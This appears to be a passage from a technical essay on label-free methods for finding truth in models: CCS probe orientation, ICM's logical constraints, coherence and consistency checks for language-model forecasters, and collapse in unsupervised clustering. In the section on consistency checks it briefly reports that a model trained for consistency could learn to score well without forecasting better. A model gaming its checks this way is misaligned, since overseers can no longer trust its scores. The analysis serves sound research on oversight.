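Burns and colleagues suggest using "and" to decide which side of a CCS probe means "true". The smallest example has three statements, A, B and C, where C is "A and B", along with the denial of each. Six statements have 64 labelings. Negation alone leaves 8, one for each way of labeling A, B and C, and these form 4 flip pairs. The conjunction then removes half of the 8:

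| Flip pair (labels of A, B, C) | What the conjunction leaves |
|---|---|
| TTT and FFF | Both |
| TTF and FFT | Neither |
| TFF and FTT | TFF |
| FTF and TFT | FTF |

The conjunction constraint leaves four labelings of A, B and their conjunction. It excludes the flips of two of them, but TTT and FFF are flips of each other and both remain. If A and B are both true, so is their conjunction, and if both are false, the conjunction is false too. So when all three statements share a label, the constraint doesn't determine whether that label is true or false.

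The method in Burns and colleagues' appendix therefore starts from two statements that the probe has put in different groups. Suppose these are "The Titanic sank" and "Kittens hatch from eggs". Whichever one is true, the other is false, so "The Titanic sank and kittens hatch from eggs" must be false, and the group it lands in is the false one. Joining the statements with "or" gives a sentence that must be true, which identifies the other group.

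This requirement is easy to meet when the data contain negations. If A and B are in the same group, then A and "not B" are in different groups, so the designer can use the conjunction "A and not B" instead. An objective that includes both "A and B" and "A and not B" breaks the flip whatever the truth values of A and B.

The method's requirements for the model are harder to meet. By De Morgan's law, the flipped labeling breaks the rule for "and" but satisfies the rule for "or". After a flip, "A and B" counts as true whenever at least one of its parts does. So the information about which group is "true" comes entirely from the word "and". If the probe's output on a joined sentence reflects only the last clause, the sentences will land in both groups about equally, and the method gives no answer. If the output is high whenever either clause is true, the method gives a clear answer, but with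 the groups reversed.

Burns and colleagues note that CCS works only if the model can evaluate the truth of an input and does so while reading it. That is a stronger assumption for joined sentences, especially since the probe was trained only on simple ones. A designer can check part of it without any known answers. For two statements in different groups, the "and" sentence and the "or" sentence must land in opposite groups. If they usually land together, the probe isn't responding to the connective and can't be used to tell which group is true. The check can't detect a probe that has "and" and "or" reversed, because that probe would also put the two sentences in opposite groups.

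Burns and colleagues say the trick works in principle, but their own evaluations keep the better of the two namings instead of relying on it. Wen and colleagues did the same for CCS when they compared it with ICM. Both papers therefore report CCS's accuracy as if the orientation problem were already solved, so their figures are no evidence on whether conjunctions can solve it.

### The constraints in ICM

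ICM adds logical constraints to its mutual predictability score to block constant labelings. The constraints differ between datasets, and so do the results of the two tests.

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and a language model has written several solutions to each. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several candidate answers. The labels mark each solution or answer as right or wrong. For both datasets, Wen and colleagues give the constraint as "two different answers cannot both be true". The constraint was meant to exclude both constant labelings, but it excludes only the all-true one, because labeling every answer false satisfies it.

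Mutual exclusion does better on the flip. If a question has k answers that all contradict one another, the constraint allows k + 1 labelings, one in which no answer is true and k in which exactly one is. When k is 3 or more, flipping any of these makes at least two answers true, so the constraint rules out the flip of every allowed labeling. When k is 2, TF and FT are both allowed, and each is the flip of the other.

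Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who compared ICM with simpler methods on the same datasets, enforced the rule for GSM8K by marking as true only the conflicting answer in which the model is most confident, and only if its confidence is above zero. If the model leans toward "false" on every answer, all of them are labeled false without violating any constraint.

Shrivastava and colleagues describe a consistency check for TruthfulQA that differs from the one in the text of the ICM paper. In their account, two answers to a question must get the same label exactly when they have the same correct label, so the check uses the correct labels. For a question with six answers, this cuts the 64 possible labelings to two, the right one and its flip. If the model is sure about one answer, the check then fixes the other five. They conclude that some of ICM's performance on TruthfulQA may be due to this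 leaked information about the correct labels.

The rule also does worse on both tests than the constraint it replaced. It still allows the labels within any question to be flipped, and when all the answers to a question are wrong, it allows labeling them all true as well as all false. The paper's example is a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, with several contradictory answers that are all wrong. A language model can still assign the all-true labeling a low probability because the answers contradict one another, but then the model's predictions, rather than the constraint, exclude that labeling.

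For Alpaca, a dataset of paired replies to user requests, the constraint is asymmetry, meaning that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". In one place, Wen and colleagues write that the two claims can't both be true, which allows both to be false. In an appendix, they require the two labels to differ. This stricter form excludes both constant labelings, which matters because the search nearly always collapsed on this dataset without the constraint. But as with any set of comparisons, it still allows the flip.

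Their example in the appendix has four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The constraints cut 16 labelings to 4, in two flip pairs, and mutual predictability must select among these. It favours giving statements 2 and 4 the same label, which selects one pair. Wen and colleagues expect the model to find "true" more likely than "false" for both statements, which selects one labeling within that pair. The orientation therefore depends on the model's understanding of "harmless" and "true". A model with a strong but mistaken idea of harmlessness would satisfy the same constraints.

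ICM also shows that penalizing inconsistency in a score doesn't necessarily prevent it. The score is α times the predictability, which is a sum of log-probabilities, minus the number of inconsistent pairs. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, so a gain of a few hundredths in total log-probability outweighs one broken constraint. They report that maximizing the score alone left many inconsistent labels. Their search therefore repairs each inconsistent pair by trying every consistent combination of labels for the two items and keeping the one with the highest score. The table's "No" entries hold in practice only with such a repair or a very large penalty.

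### Combining constraints

If every constraint in a set allows all-false, then all-false satisfies the whole set, however many constraints there are. The same is true of all-true. And if every constraint is complementive, the flip of every solution is a solution. The designer therefore needs

- at least one constraint that forbids all-true,
- at least one that forbids all-false, and
- at least one that isn't complementive.

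A single constraint may rule out more than one degenerate solution, and the right labeling must satisfy every constraint. Negation excludes both the all-true and all-false labelings, and a conjunction breaks the flip.

In the other direction, Creignou and Hebrard's proof shows that one constraint of each of the three kinds can be combined into a condition on two statements that holds only if a particular one is false and the other true. If all the constraints are complementive, the best possible condition makes the two statements differ but doesn't determine which is true. Their construction can apply the constraints to any statements, but a designer can use a constraint only where it is true of the actual statements, so having all three kinds is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. In the example above, the conjunction of A and B broke the flip for only two of the four remaining labelings.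 The safest procedure is to write out the labelings for a small group of real statements, pair each with its flip, and check which pairs still both satisfy the constraints.

A constraint can rule out a flip only among the statements it connects. In a dataset of a thousand questions, one conjunction of A and B rules out flipping every label, but it still allows a labeling that is right about A and B and reversed on the other 998 questions. Something else has to link the questions. In CCS, the probe does this by using one direction for all of them. In ICM, the language model's predictions link them, but the links may be stronger between some topics than others.

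Constraints that exclude constant labelings can still allow a labeling that treats every answer the same way. Suppose a designer adds the denial of each answer to the GSM8K data, so that the labels can no longer all be the same. The labeling that rejects every answer and accepts every denial still satisfies both the negation constraint and the "not both true" constraint. Logic alone can't exclude this labeling, because all the candidate answers to any one question could be wrong. To exclude it, the designer has to assume something about how many answers are right.

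Even the complete set of constraints leaves all 1,024 patterns of answers to the ten questions about strawberries and the Titanic available, because the label of a sentence built with "and", "or" or "not" follows from the labels of its parts. One of these patterns is the labeling by mood, which satisfies every constraint as long as it treats "A and B" as true exactly when it treats both parts as true. The extra sentences may still help in practice, since the probe would need a direction in the activations that sorts simple statements by mood and also combines them the way "and" does, and fewer directions are likely to do both. Whether this excludes a salient rival property depends on the model's activations and has to be tested there. If the probe assigns probabilities instead of labels, the constraints exclude even less, because assigning one half to every statement satisfies most of them.

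## Coherent probabilities that carry no information

A designer can stop a probe from assigning one half to every statement by adding compound statements that make those answers inconsistent. But any set of statements has an assignment of probabilities that passes every logical test and carries no information about which statements are true. Someone can construct this assignment knowing only how the statements are logically connected, not what they are about.

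### What coherence demands

Probabilities for a set of statements are *coherent* if they come from some weighting of the consistent ways to label the statements true or false. The weights must be zero or more and add up to 1, and the probability of a statement is the total weight of the labelings that make it true. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, illustrate this with the statements that it is warm, that it is rainy, and that it is both. If the weights are, say, 0.4 for warm and dry, 0.2 for warm and rainy, 0.1 for cold and rainy, and 0.3 for cold and dry, the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

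Cruz (2022) traces an older definition of coherence, based on bets, to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. A bookmaker buys and sells tickets that pay 1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. She prices each ticket at the probability she assigns to the statement. Her probabilities are coherent if no customer can make a *Dutch book*, a set of trades that guarantees the customer a profit.

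Suppose she assigns one half to each of A, "A and B" and "A and not B". A customer buys a ticket on A from her for 0.5 and sells her tickets on the other two for 0.5 each, which leaves him 0.5 ahead. If A is true, he collects 1 and owes her 1 on whichever of the other two statements is true, and if A is false, no ticket pays out, so he keeps the 0.5 either way.

The two definitions agree. Let pᵢ be the price of a ticket on statement i and sᵢ the number of tickets the customer buys (negative if he sells). Let vᵢ be 1 if a given labeling makes the statement true and 0 otherwise. His profit under that labeling is the sum of sᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) over the statements.

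- If the prices are a weighted average of consistent labelings, vᵢ averages to pᵢ under those weights, so his profit averages to zero. It can't be positive under every labeling.
- If the prices are not such an average, they form a point outside the region that the weighted averages fill. A flat surface then separates the point from the region. If the customer buys and sells in proportions given by the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing toward the region, he makes a profit under every labeling.

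Incoherence also reduces accuracy. Hess and Levine show that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast is more accurate whatever happens. In the example, three answers of one half have a total squared error of 0.75 in every case. Changing them to ⅔ for A and ⅓ for each joined statement reduces the error to 0.67 in every case. But someone who knows nothing about A or B can make this correction, so the improvement doesn't show that she has learned about either.

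### Equal weight for every consistent labeling

The *uniform forecaster* gives every consistent labeling the same weight. If there are m consistent labelings, her probability for a statement is the number of them that make it true, divided by m. She passes every coherence test because each one checks for a property that all weighted averages of consistent labelings share, and her probabilities are one of these averages. Adding statements changes the list of consistent labelings, but she can give equal weights to the new list too.

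Here is the calculation for A, B and "A and B", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Consistent labeling | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Assigning one half to all three statements is also coherent, since it is the average of the first and last labelings. But these probabilities imply that A and B always have the same truth value, which is a substantive claim and usually wrong. The uniform forecaster makes no such claim. On the ten questions about strawberries and the Titanic, she gives each of the 1,024 patterns of answers the same probability, so she provides none of the ten bits needed to identify the right pattern.

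### A forecaster who knows only the base rate

Coherence is a weak requirement, so a designer might also ask for *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if 60% of the statements she assigns a probability of 60% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

Six of the ten questions have the answer "Yes". Suppose a forecaster knows only this *base rate*. Of the 1,024 patterns, 210 have exactly six "Yes" answers, and she gives these equal weight. Her probabilities are coherent because they are a weighted average of consistent patterns. They are 0.6 for every "Yes" statement and 0.4 for every "No" statement. They are also calibrated, since six of the ten "Yes" statements and four of the ten "No" statements are true. Even for joined statements, they are right on average. For any two questions, she assigns ⅓ to "both answers are Yes", which is true of 15 of the 45 pairs.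 But she gives the same probability to the Titanic having sunk as to kittens hatching from eggs, because her probabilities don't distinguish the questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No".

Contrast pairs make calibration even easier, because exactly half of the statements are true whatever the questions are. A forecaster who assigns probability one half to all twenty statements is perfectly calibrated over the set without knowing the base rate.

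### Murphy's decomposition

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so a low score is good. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. Group the forecasts by their stated probability. Let f be the probability stated in a group, o the share of that group that came true, and ō the share of all the statements that came true. Then

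Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

where each average counts a group in proportion to its size. The first part, *reliability*, measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. *Resolution*, which the formula subtracts, measures how far the forecaster's groups differ in how often they came true. *Uncertainty* depends only on the outcomes, and every forecaster faces the same amount.

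The table gives these quantities for six forecasters who state the probability that the answer to each of the ten questions is "Yes". The cautious forecaster assigns 0.8 to questions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 and 0.4 to the other five.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, stated with certainty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Cautious, partly informed | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
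| Base rate, 0.6 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One half every time | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Certain "Yes" if cheerful, "No" if grim | 0.26 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Right answers with "Yes" and "No" swapped | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Only resolution distinguishes the base-rate forecaster from one who knows something about the individual questions. Her reliability is zero, like that of the forecaster with the right answers, but her resolution is zero too. Resolution is also zero for the forecaster who goes by mood, because three of the five cheerful questions and three of the five grim ones have the answer "Yes". It is as high for the swapped answers as for the right ones, because swapping preserves the information, and the mistake shows up in reliability instead.

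A designer who has no labels cannot compute resolution, because o depends on the outcomes. The nearest substitute is the variance of the stated probabilities, which can be calculated without outcomes. For a calibrated forecaster, the variance equals the resolution, since f and o are the same in every group. But checking calibration also requires outcomes. The forecaster who goes by mood is uncalibrated, and has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible, but no resolution.

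### Consistency checks for language models

Coherence tests are useful for forecasting because outcomes may not be known for years. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events and measured how badly their answers violated rules of probability. The table compares GPT-4's average violations with those of a forecaster who always answers 0.5.

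| Check | Size of a violation | GPT-4 | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | Largest gap between rewordings of a question | 0.13 | 0 |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the gap between P(A given B)·P(B) and P(B given A)·P(A) | 0.25 | 0 |

The constant forecaster passes every check. Fluri and colleagues don't discuss such a forecaster, but they present the checks as a way to find errors and caution that passing simple checks would not justify absolute trust in a model. They are right, because a violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a forecaster that knows nothing can still pass. The same limit applies to their legal experiment, in which GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model denied bail but would have granted it to a defendant with a worse criminal record. A model that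 denied bail to everyone would have had no such cases.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten checks and score violations of each by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The betting prices change as the trader bets, which keeps the profit finite. A forecaster fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, about what a trader could make from someone who assigns 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation.

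They point out that always answering 50% passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and *expected evidence*, which requires P(A) to equal the average of its values given B and given not-B, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B. In fact, it passes seven of the ten. It fails only these three:

- *But*: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A, but B)
- *Cond*: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)
- *CondCond*: the same rule for three events

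A forecaster can pass all ten consistency checks by looking only at the form of the question, although Paleka and colleagues expect consistency on a variety of checks to be difficult "without a consistent world model". She answers 0.5 to simple and conditional questions, 0.25 to "A and B" and to "B but not A", 0.75 to "A or B", and 0.125 to "A and B and C". These are the uniform forecaster's answers when the simple questions are logically independent. The answers also pass when one event implies another, because none of the ten checks combines an implication with a compound statement such as "A and B".

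The table shows the profit formula's results for the two empty forecasters and the averages that Paleka and colleagues report for two OpenAI models on questions drawn from news articles.

| Check | Always 0.5 | By form of question | GPT-4o mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But | 0.170 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| Cond | 0.069 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.07 |
| CondCond | 0.185 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.04 |
| Average of the other seven | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
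| Average of all ten | 0.042 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.06 |

So even the cruder of the two uninformative forecasters is more consistent overall than o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues describe as one of the best reasoning models at the time.

Despite this, consistency did predict accuracy among the models tested. The correlation between average trading profit and Brier score was 0.49 on the news questions and 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites. The paper attributes part of this to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. It also excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering one half. On the news questions, the three checks that "always 0.5" fails had the highest correlations with accuracy, between 0.63 and 0.75. Negation had a correlation of −0.36, possibly because a model can do well on it by hedging. The pattern was weaker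 on the website questions, where "But", one of the three checks, reached only 0.20.

The correlation also does not show what happens when someone optimizes for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini a question and its negation, then adjusts the answers to remove the trader's profit. After four rounds, the average violation on negation fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score rose from 0.185 to 0.201 and the violation on CondCond rose from 0.084 to 0.136. Adjusting for expected evidence instead improved the Brier score to 0.173. They conclude that the gains in accuracy are not reliable and warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting better.

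They also published 3,000 sets of logically related questions that resolve by 2028. A forecaster who set her probabilities using only the form of each question would get a perfect consistency score on them today. Her failure to distinguish events that happen from events that don't could be measured only as the questions resolved.

### Rewarding decisiveness

The usual remedy is to penalize probabilities near one half, as the confidence term in CCS does. Hess and Levine interpret the CCS loss as a measure of incoherence plus a measure of indecisiveness, and propose generalizing both parts to train probes that are coherent and decisive on any set of logically related statements. The incoherence part would measure how far the probe's answers are from the nearest coherent ones. For indecisiveness, they consider several measures, including entropy and the distance from the least decisive coherent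 beliefs. They don't report any experiments with these probes.

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a probability p, in bits, as −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. An entropy penalty therefore affects the uniform forecaster less on conjunctions than on simple statements. Her 0.25 for "A and B" has an entropy of 0.81, and her 1/1,024 for a conjunction of ten independent statements has an entropy of about 0.01. A dataset with many long conjunctions would make her look decisive, although she knows nothing about the parts. Scoring forecasts by their distance from the uniform forecaster's probabilities avoids this, because she then gets no credit for small numbers that follow from logic alone.

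The base-rate forecaster is harder to exclude. If 99% of the answers are "No", she assigns 0.01 to every "Yes" statement. These answers have an entropy of 0.08 and a confidence penalty of 0.0001 in CCS, so a decisiveness term hardly affects her. Yet her resolution is zero, because she gives every question the same probability. This matters most when the designer cares about the rare answer, as with the catastrophic plans mentioned earlier. Paleka and colleagues also had skewed answers, because most questions that a language model writes from a news article resolve to "Yes". They balanced the answers by having a model change key details in the questions, such as names.

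### Questions that deserve one half

A decisiveness term also penalizes a probe for answering one half when that is the correct probability, as it is for a fair coin landing heads and, given what anyone can know beforehand, for many close elections. If a question has no answer, perhaps because it rests on a false assumption, one half is also the most sensible output for a probe whose probabilities for "Yes" and "No" must add up to 1.

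Reducing the weight of a penalty on uncertainty doesn't stop it from leading to certainty about a coin toss. Suppose that a label-free objective adds λp(1 − p) to its measure of incoherence, where p is the probability of heads and λ is a positive weight. The incoherence is zero at every value of p, provided that tails gets 1 − p. The total is therefore lowest at p = 0 and p = 1, which tie, however small λ is.

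Outcomes would change this. If the event happens with frequency q and the objective also includes the squared error, the average total is lowest at

p = (q − λ/2) / (1 − λ)

as long as λ is below 1 and the result lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the coin toss keeps its probability of one half. Events with frequencies of 0.7 and 0.9 get 0.75 and 1, so the forecasts are still too confident, but the squared error limits the damage. A label-free objective has nothing to play this part, and the only limits on its confidence come from the coherence conditions and from what the probe is able to represent.

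The confidence term does the least harm when every question has a settled answer, because the correct probabilities are then all 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues mostly used such questions. On mixed data, a designer who can tell which questions are settled can apply the term only to those.

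## Requiring balanced classes: collapse in unsupervised clustering

Logical constraints need statements that contradict or imply one another. Unlabeled photographs don't provide these, because one photograph showing a truck doesn't prevent the next from showing one too. Designers of clustering programs therefore require or reward classes of similar size, which prevents collapse to a single label. But the real classes in the data may not be of similar size.

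### Training on self-assigned labels

An image classifier usually learns from photographs that people have labeled. The network gives each photograph x a probability for every class, and training minimizes the *cross-entropy*,

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where N is the number of photographs and yᵢ is the label of photograph i. The loss reaches zero only if the network gives every correct label a probability of 1, and when the labels differ, the network has to tell the photographs apart to do this.

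*Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) points out that if a program chooses the labels as well as training the network, it can give every photograph the same label. The network can then output that label with certainty whatever the picture shows, which brings the loss to zero, its lowest possible value. Grouping the photographs by *k-means*, which places k centres so that each item is close to one of them, has the same problem if the program also trains the network. The network can map every photograph to a single point, and if all the centres are at that point, every distance is zero.

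*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepCluster, which avoids collapse by alternating between two steps. It groups the network's outputs by k-means, then trains the network to predict the groups. Asano and colleagues explain why this usually works. The network doesn't change during the grouping step, so the centres have to spread out to cover the data. The labels don't change during the training step, so the network has to separate the groups. But the two steps don't minimize a common objective, which makes it hard to predict where the alternation will end up.

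### Refilling empty clusters

Alternation slows collapse but doesn't rule it out, so DeepCluster has two further safeguards. When a cluster becomes empty, DeepCluster picks a non-empty cluster at random, uses a slightly shifted copy of its centre as the empty cluster's new centre, and divides the non-empty cluster's items between the two. *Unsupervised Image Classification for Deep Representation Learning* (2020) describes a later variant that splits the largest class in half instead, and reports that classes become empty only at the start of training.

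Filling every cluster isn't enough to prevent collapse, because a cluster with one item counts as filled. Suppose 1,000 photographs fall into ten clusters, with 991 in one and one in each of the others. A network that ignores its input and outputs these proportions has a cross-entropy of only 0.07. DeepCluster therefore samples its training photographs evenly across the clusters, which is equivalent to weighting each photograph by the inverse of its cluster's size. Under this weighting, a network that ignores its input does best by giving each cluster a probability of one tenth, and its loss rises to 2.30.

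These safeguards act on the training procedure and don't explicitly favor any class sizes. But *Unsupervised Image Classification for Deep Representation Learning* suggests that sampling evenly across classes implicitly pushes the labels toward classes of equal size.

### Firm but fair

Other designers put the preference into the objective. In 1991, Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, proposed maximizing

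I = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

where a prediction is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes for one item, and H is its entropy. The first term is large when the classifier uses the classes equally often overall, and the second is small when it is confident about each item. They called this criterion "firm but fair". It equals the mutual information between the items and their labels, which is the amount that an item tells us about its label.

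The table uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in *nats* (0.693 nats is one bit).

| Labeling, two classes | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: every item certainly in class A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform: one half for each class, every item | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half the items certainly in A, half certainly in B | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Each empty labeling satisfies one term perfectly and fails the other, so both score zero, which is the lowest possible score.

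However, the criterion doesn't determine which items belong together. Bridle and colleagues warn that any confident labeling with equal classes is a global maximum, whether or not the classes are natural. For the ten questions about strawberries and the Titanic, 252 of the 1,024 patterns of answers, including the mood labeling, have five "Yes" and five "No" and score 0.693. The right answers, six "Yes" and four "No", score 0.673.

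A high score also does not show that the data have any classes. As an illustration, Bridle and colleagues trained a ten-class classifier on 30 points drawn from a single round cloud. It divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points.

Choosing among the balanced labelings therefore requires another criterion. *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (Gomes, Krause and Perona, 2010) adds a penalty on the classifier's weights, which favours simple boundaries. They note that without this penalty, the classifier tends to break the data into many fragments, and a flexible enough one can put each item in its own class. If the balance term is removed instead, the classifier tends to merge classes by deleting the boundaries between them. With both terms, a classifier that began with 50 classes on a toy dataset of three clusters ended with items in only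 three classes.

Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*, replaced the weight penalty with a requirement that the prediction stay the same when the program slightly alters the input. Their method, IMSAT, sorted the handwritten digits of MNIST with 98.4% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for a deep network with the weight penalty. On Omniglot, a set of characters from many alphabets, accuracy was 24.0% when the alterations were small perturbations and 70.0% when the program also rotated, stretched and shifted the characters. The balance term was the same in both runs. The improvement came from telling the program that a tilted letter is still the same letter. (These accuracies use the correct labels to match clusters to classes in the most favourable way.)

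Ji, Henriques and Vedaldi (2018), in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, build the preference for balanced classes into a single quantity, the mutual information between the labels of two altered versions of an image. A constant labeling scores zero because knowing one label then gives no information about the other.

### Equal shares by optimal transport

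Asano and colleagues require *equipartition*, meaning that each of the K clusters gets exactly N/K of the N items. Finding the best labels under this rule is an *optimal transport* problem, like shipping goods from factories to warehouses at the lowest total cost. Each item is a factory with one unit to ship, each cluster is a warehouse with room for N/K units, and shipping item i to cluster y costs −log p(y | xᵢ), so less probable labels cost more. Under this rule, minimizing the cross-entropy over both the labels and the network is the same as maximizing the mutual information between the items and their labels.

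A standard solver is too slow for millions of photographs and thousands of clusters. Asano and colleagues use the *Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm*, which repeatedly rescales the table of probabilities, by cluster and then by item, until both sets of totals are right. It takes about two minutes on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs.

Here is a small example with four items and two clusters, A and B. Each cell gives an item's shares in A and B. Each item's shares should total 1, and each cluster's shares should total 2.

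| Step | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Cluster totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probabilities | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 3.00 / 1.00 |
| Scale clusters to 2 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.80 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Scale items to 1 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 2.09 / 1.91 |
| Repeat both steps | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.31 / 0.69 | 2.01 / 1.99 |

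The network favoured A for all four items, as happens at the start of a collapse. After one round, items 3 and 4 belong mostly to B, and the next training step pushes the network to separate them from items 1 and 2. With two clusters, the scaling multiplies every item's odds of being in A by the same factor, here about 0.3, so it moves the dividing line between the clusters without changing how the items rank by those odds.

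The full algorithm first raises each probability to a power λ. With λ = 10, the shares in A are about 1.00, 0.94, 0.06 and 0.00, close to a definite assignment. With λ = 0.1, all four are within 0.03 of one half. Splitting every item equally among the clusters also satisfies the required totals, so a soft version of equipartition allows the one-half solution.

Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem with SwAV, the method they introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*. SwAV solves the transport problem within each small batch of photographs, using three rounds of scaling. When they smoothed the assignments strongly (a low λ), the network gave all photographs the same representation and spread each one evenly over the clusters. They therefore keep the smoothing weak.

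A batch of 256 photographs is too small to spread evenly across 3,000 clusters, so SwAV also counts about 3,000 stored photographs from recent batches when it balances the clusters. A photograph's label then depends partly on which other photographs are counted with it.

### When the right classes are unequal

Suppose that 99 items out of 100 belong to one class and a classifier labels all of them correctly and with certainty. The average entropy of its predictions is 0 and the entropy of its average prediction is 0.056 nats, so the correct labeling scores only 0.056. A wrong labeling that splits the items evenly scores 0.693 if the classifier is certain. Even if the classifier gives each item's assigned class a probability of only two thirds, the wrong labeling scores 0.057, slightly more than the correct one. The objective of Ji and colleagues has the same problem, because a 99-to-1 labeling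 that is the same for both versions of every image also scores 0.056.

Strict equipartition limits accuracy when the true classes are unbalanced. If the larger of two classes contains a share s of the items, the best division into two equal clusters misplaces s − ½ of all items, so accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − s. The limit is 90% when the classes are 60/40 and 51% when they are 99/1. In the 99/1 case, common items outnumber rare ones 49 to 1 in the cluster they share.

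Experiments seem at first to disagree about how much unequal classes in the data matter. Asano and colleagues removed 10% of the images of one class in CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), 20% of a second class, and so on. They then classified each test image by the labeled images closest to it in the network's representations. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.6%. It fell by about the same amount, from 92.1% to 86.7%, for a network trained on the correct labels. They concluded that equipartition doesn't depend on equal classes in the data.

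Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that rewarding equal use of clusters can sharply reduce accuracy when each batch contains few classes. They trained networks on ImageNet with batches drawn evenly from 960 of the 1,000 classes, or with batches containing only a few classes, while keeping every photograph as likely to appear as before. MSN, a method that rewards equal use of its clusters, lost 17.7 points of accuracy with two classes per batch. MAE and data2vec, which compute no statistics over the batch, lost less than one point. Assran and colleagues also prove that several methods for learning representations share MSN's preference for equal clusters, including some that never form clusters explicitly.

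The number of clusters probably explains much of the difference. Asano and colleagues used 128 clusters for ten classes, so a large class could fill many clusters and a small class few. With 100 equal clusters, even two classes split 99 to 1 can be separated perfectly, with the rare items in one cluster and the common ones in the other 99. DeepCluster also did best with more clusters than classes, using 10,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But someone must decide which of the clusters to merge. Assran and colleagues' batches don't allow this kind of separation, because a batch with two kinds of object has to spread over all the clusters, which the network can do only by sorting on something other than the kind of object.

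Benchmarks with balanced classes can hide the drawback of requiring balance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (2022) notes that rewarding equal cluster sizes works when the true classes are equal in size, as in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but that most real datasets are unbalanced. Truth probes in language models also lose accuracy on unbalanced data.

### Class sizes that are skewed or unknown

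A designer who knows the class sizes can fix this easily. The entropy of the average prediction equals log K minus its *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from equal classes, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero when they are the same. Gomes and colleagues therefore let the designer replace equal classes with any reference distribution, such as one with a few large classes and many small ones. The score is then minus the sum of the average entropy of the predictions and the divergence from the reference. The table gives this score for three confident labelings of 100 items.

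| Labeling | Reference 50/50 | Reference 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, all in the common class | −0.693 | −0.010 |
| Right split, 99 and 1 | −0.637 | 0 |
| Even split, 50 and 50 | 0 | −1.614 |

With the 99/1 reference, the right labeling ranks first, but the constant labeling trails it by only 0.010, so the new reference removes most of the protection against collapse. In general, the constant labeling is penalized by −log s, where s is the reference share of its class. Knowing that one item in 100 is rare also doesn't identify which one, since the 100 labelings that each mark a single item as rare all tie.

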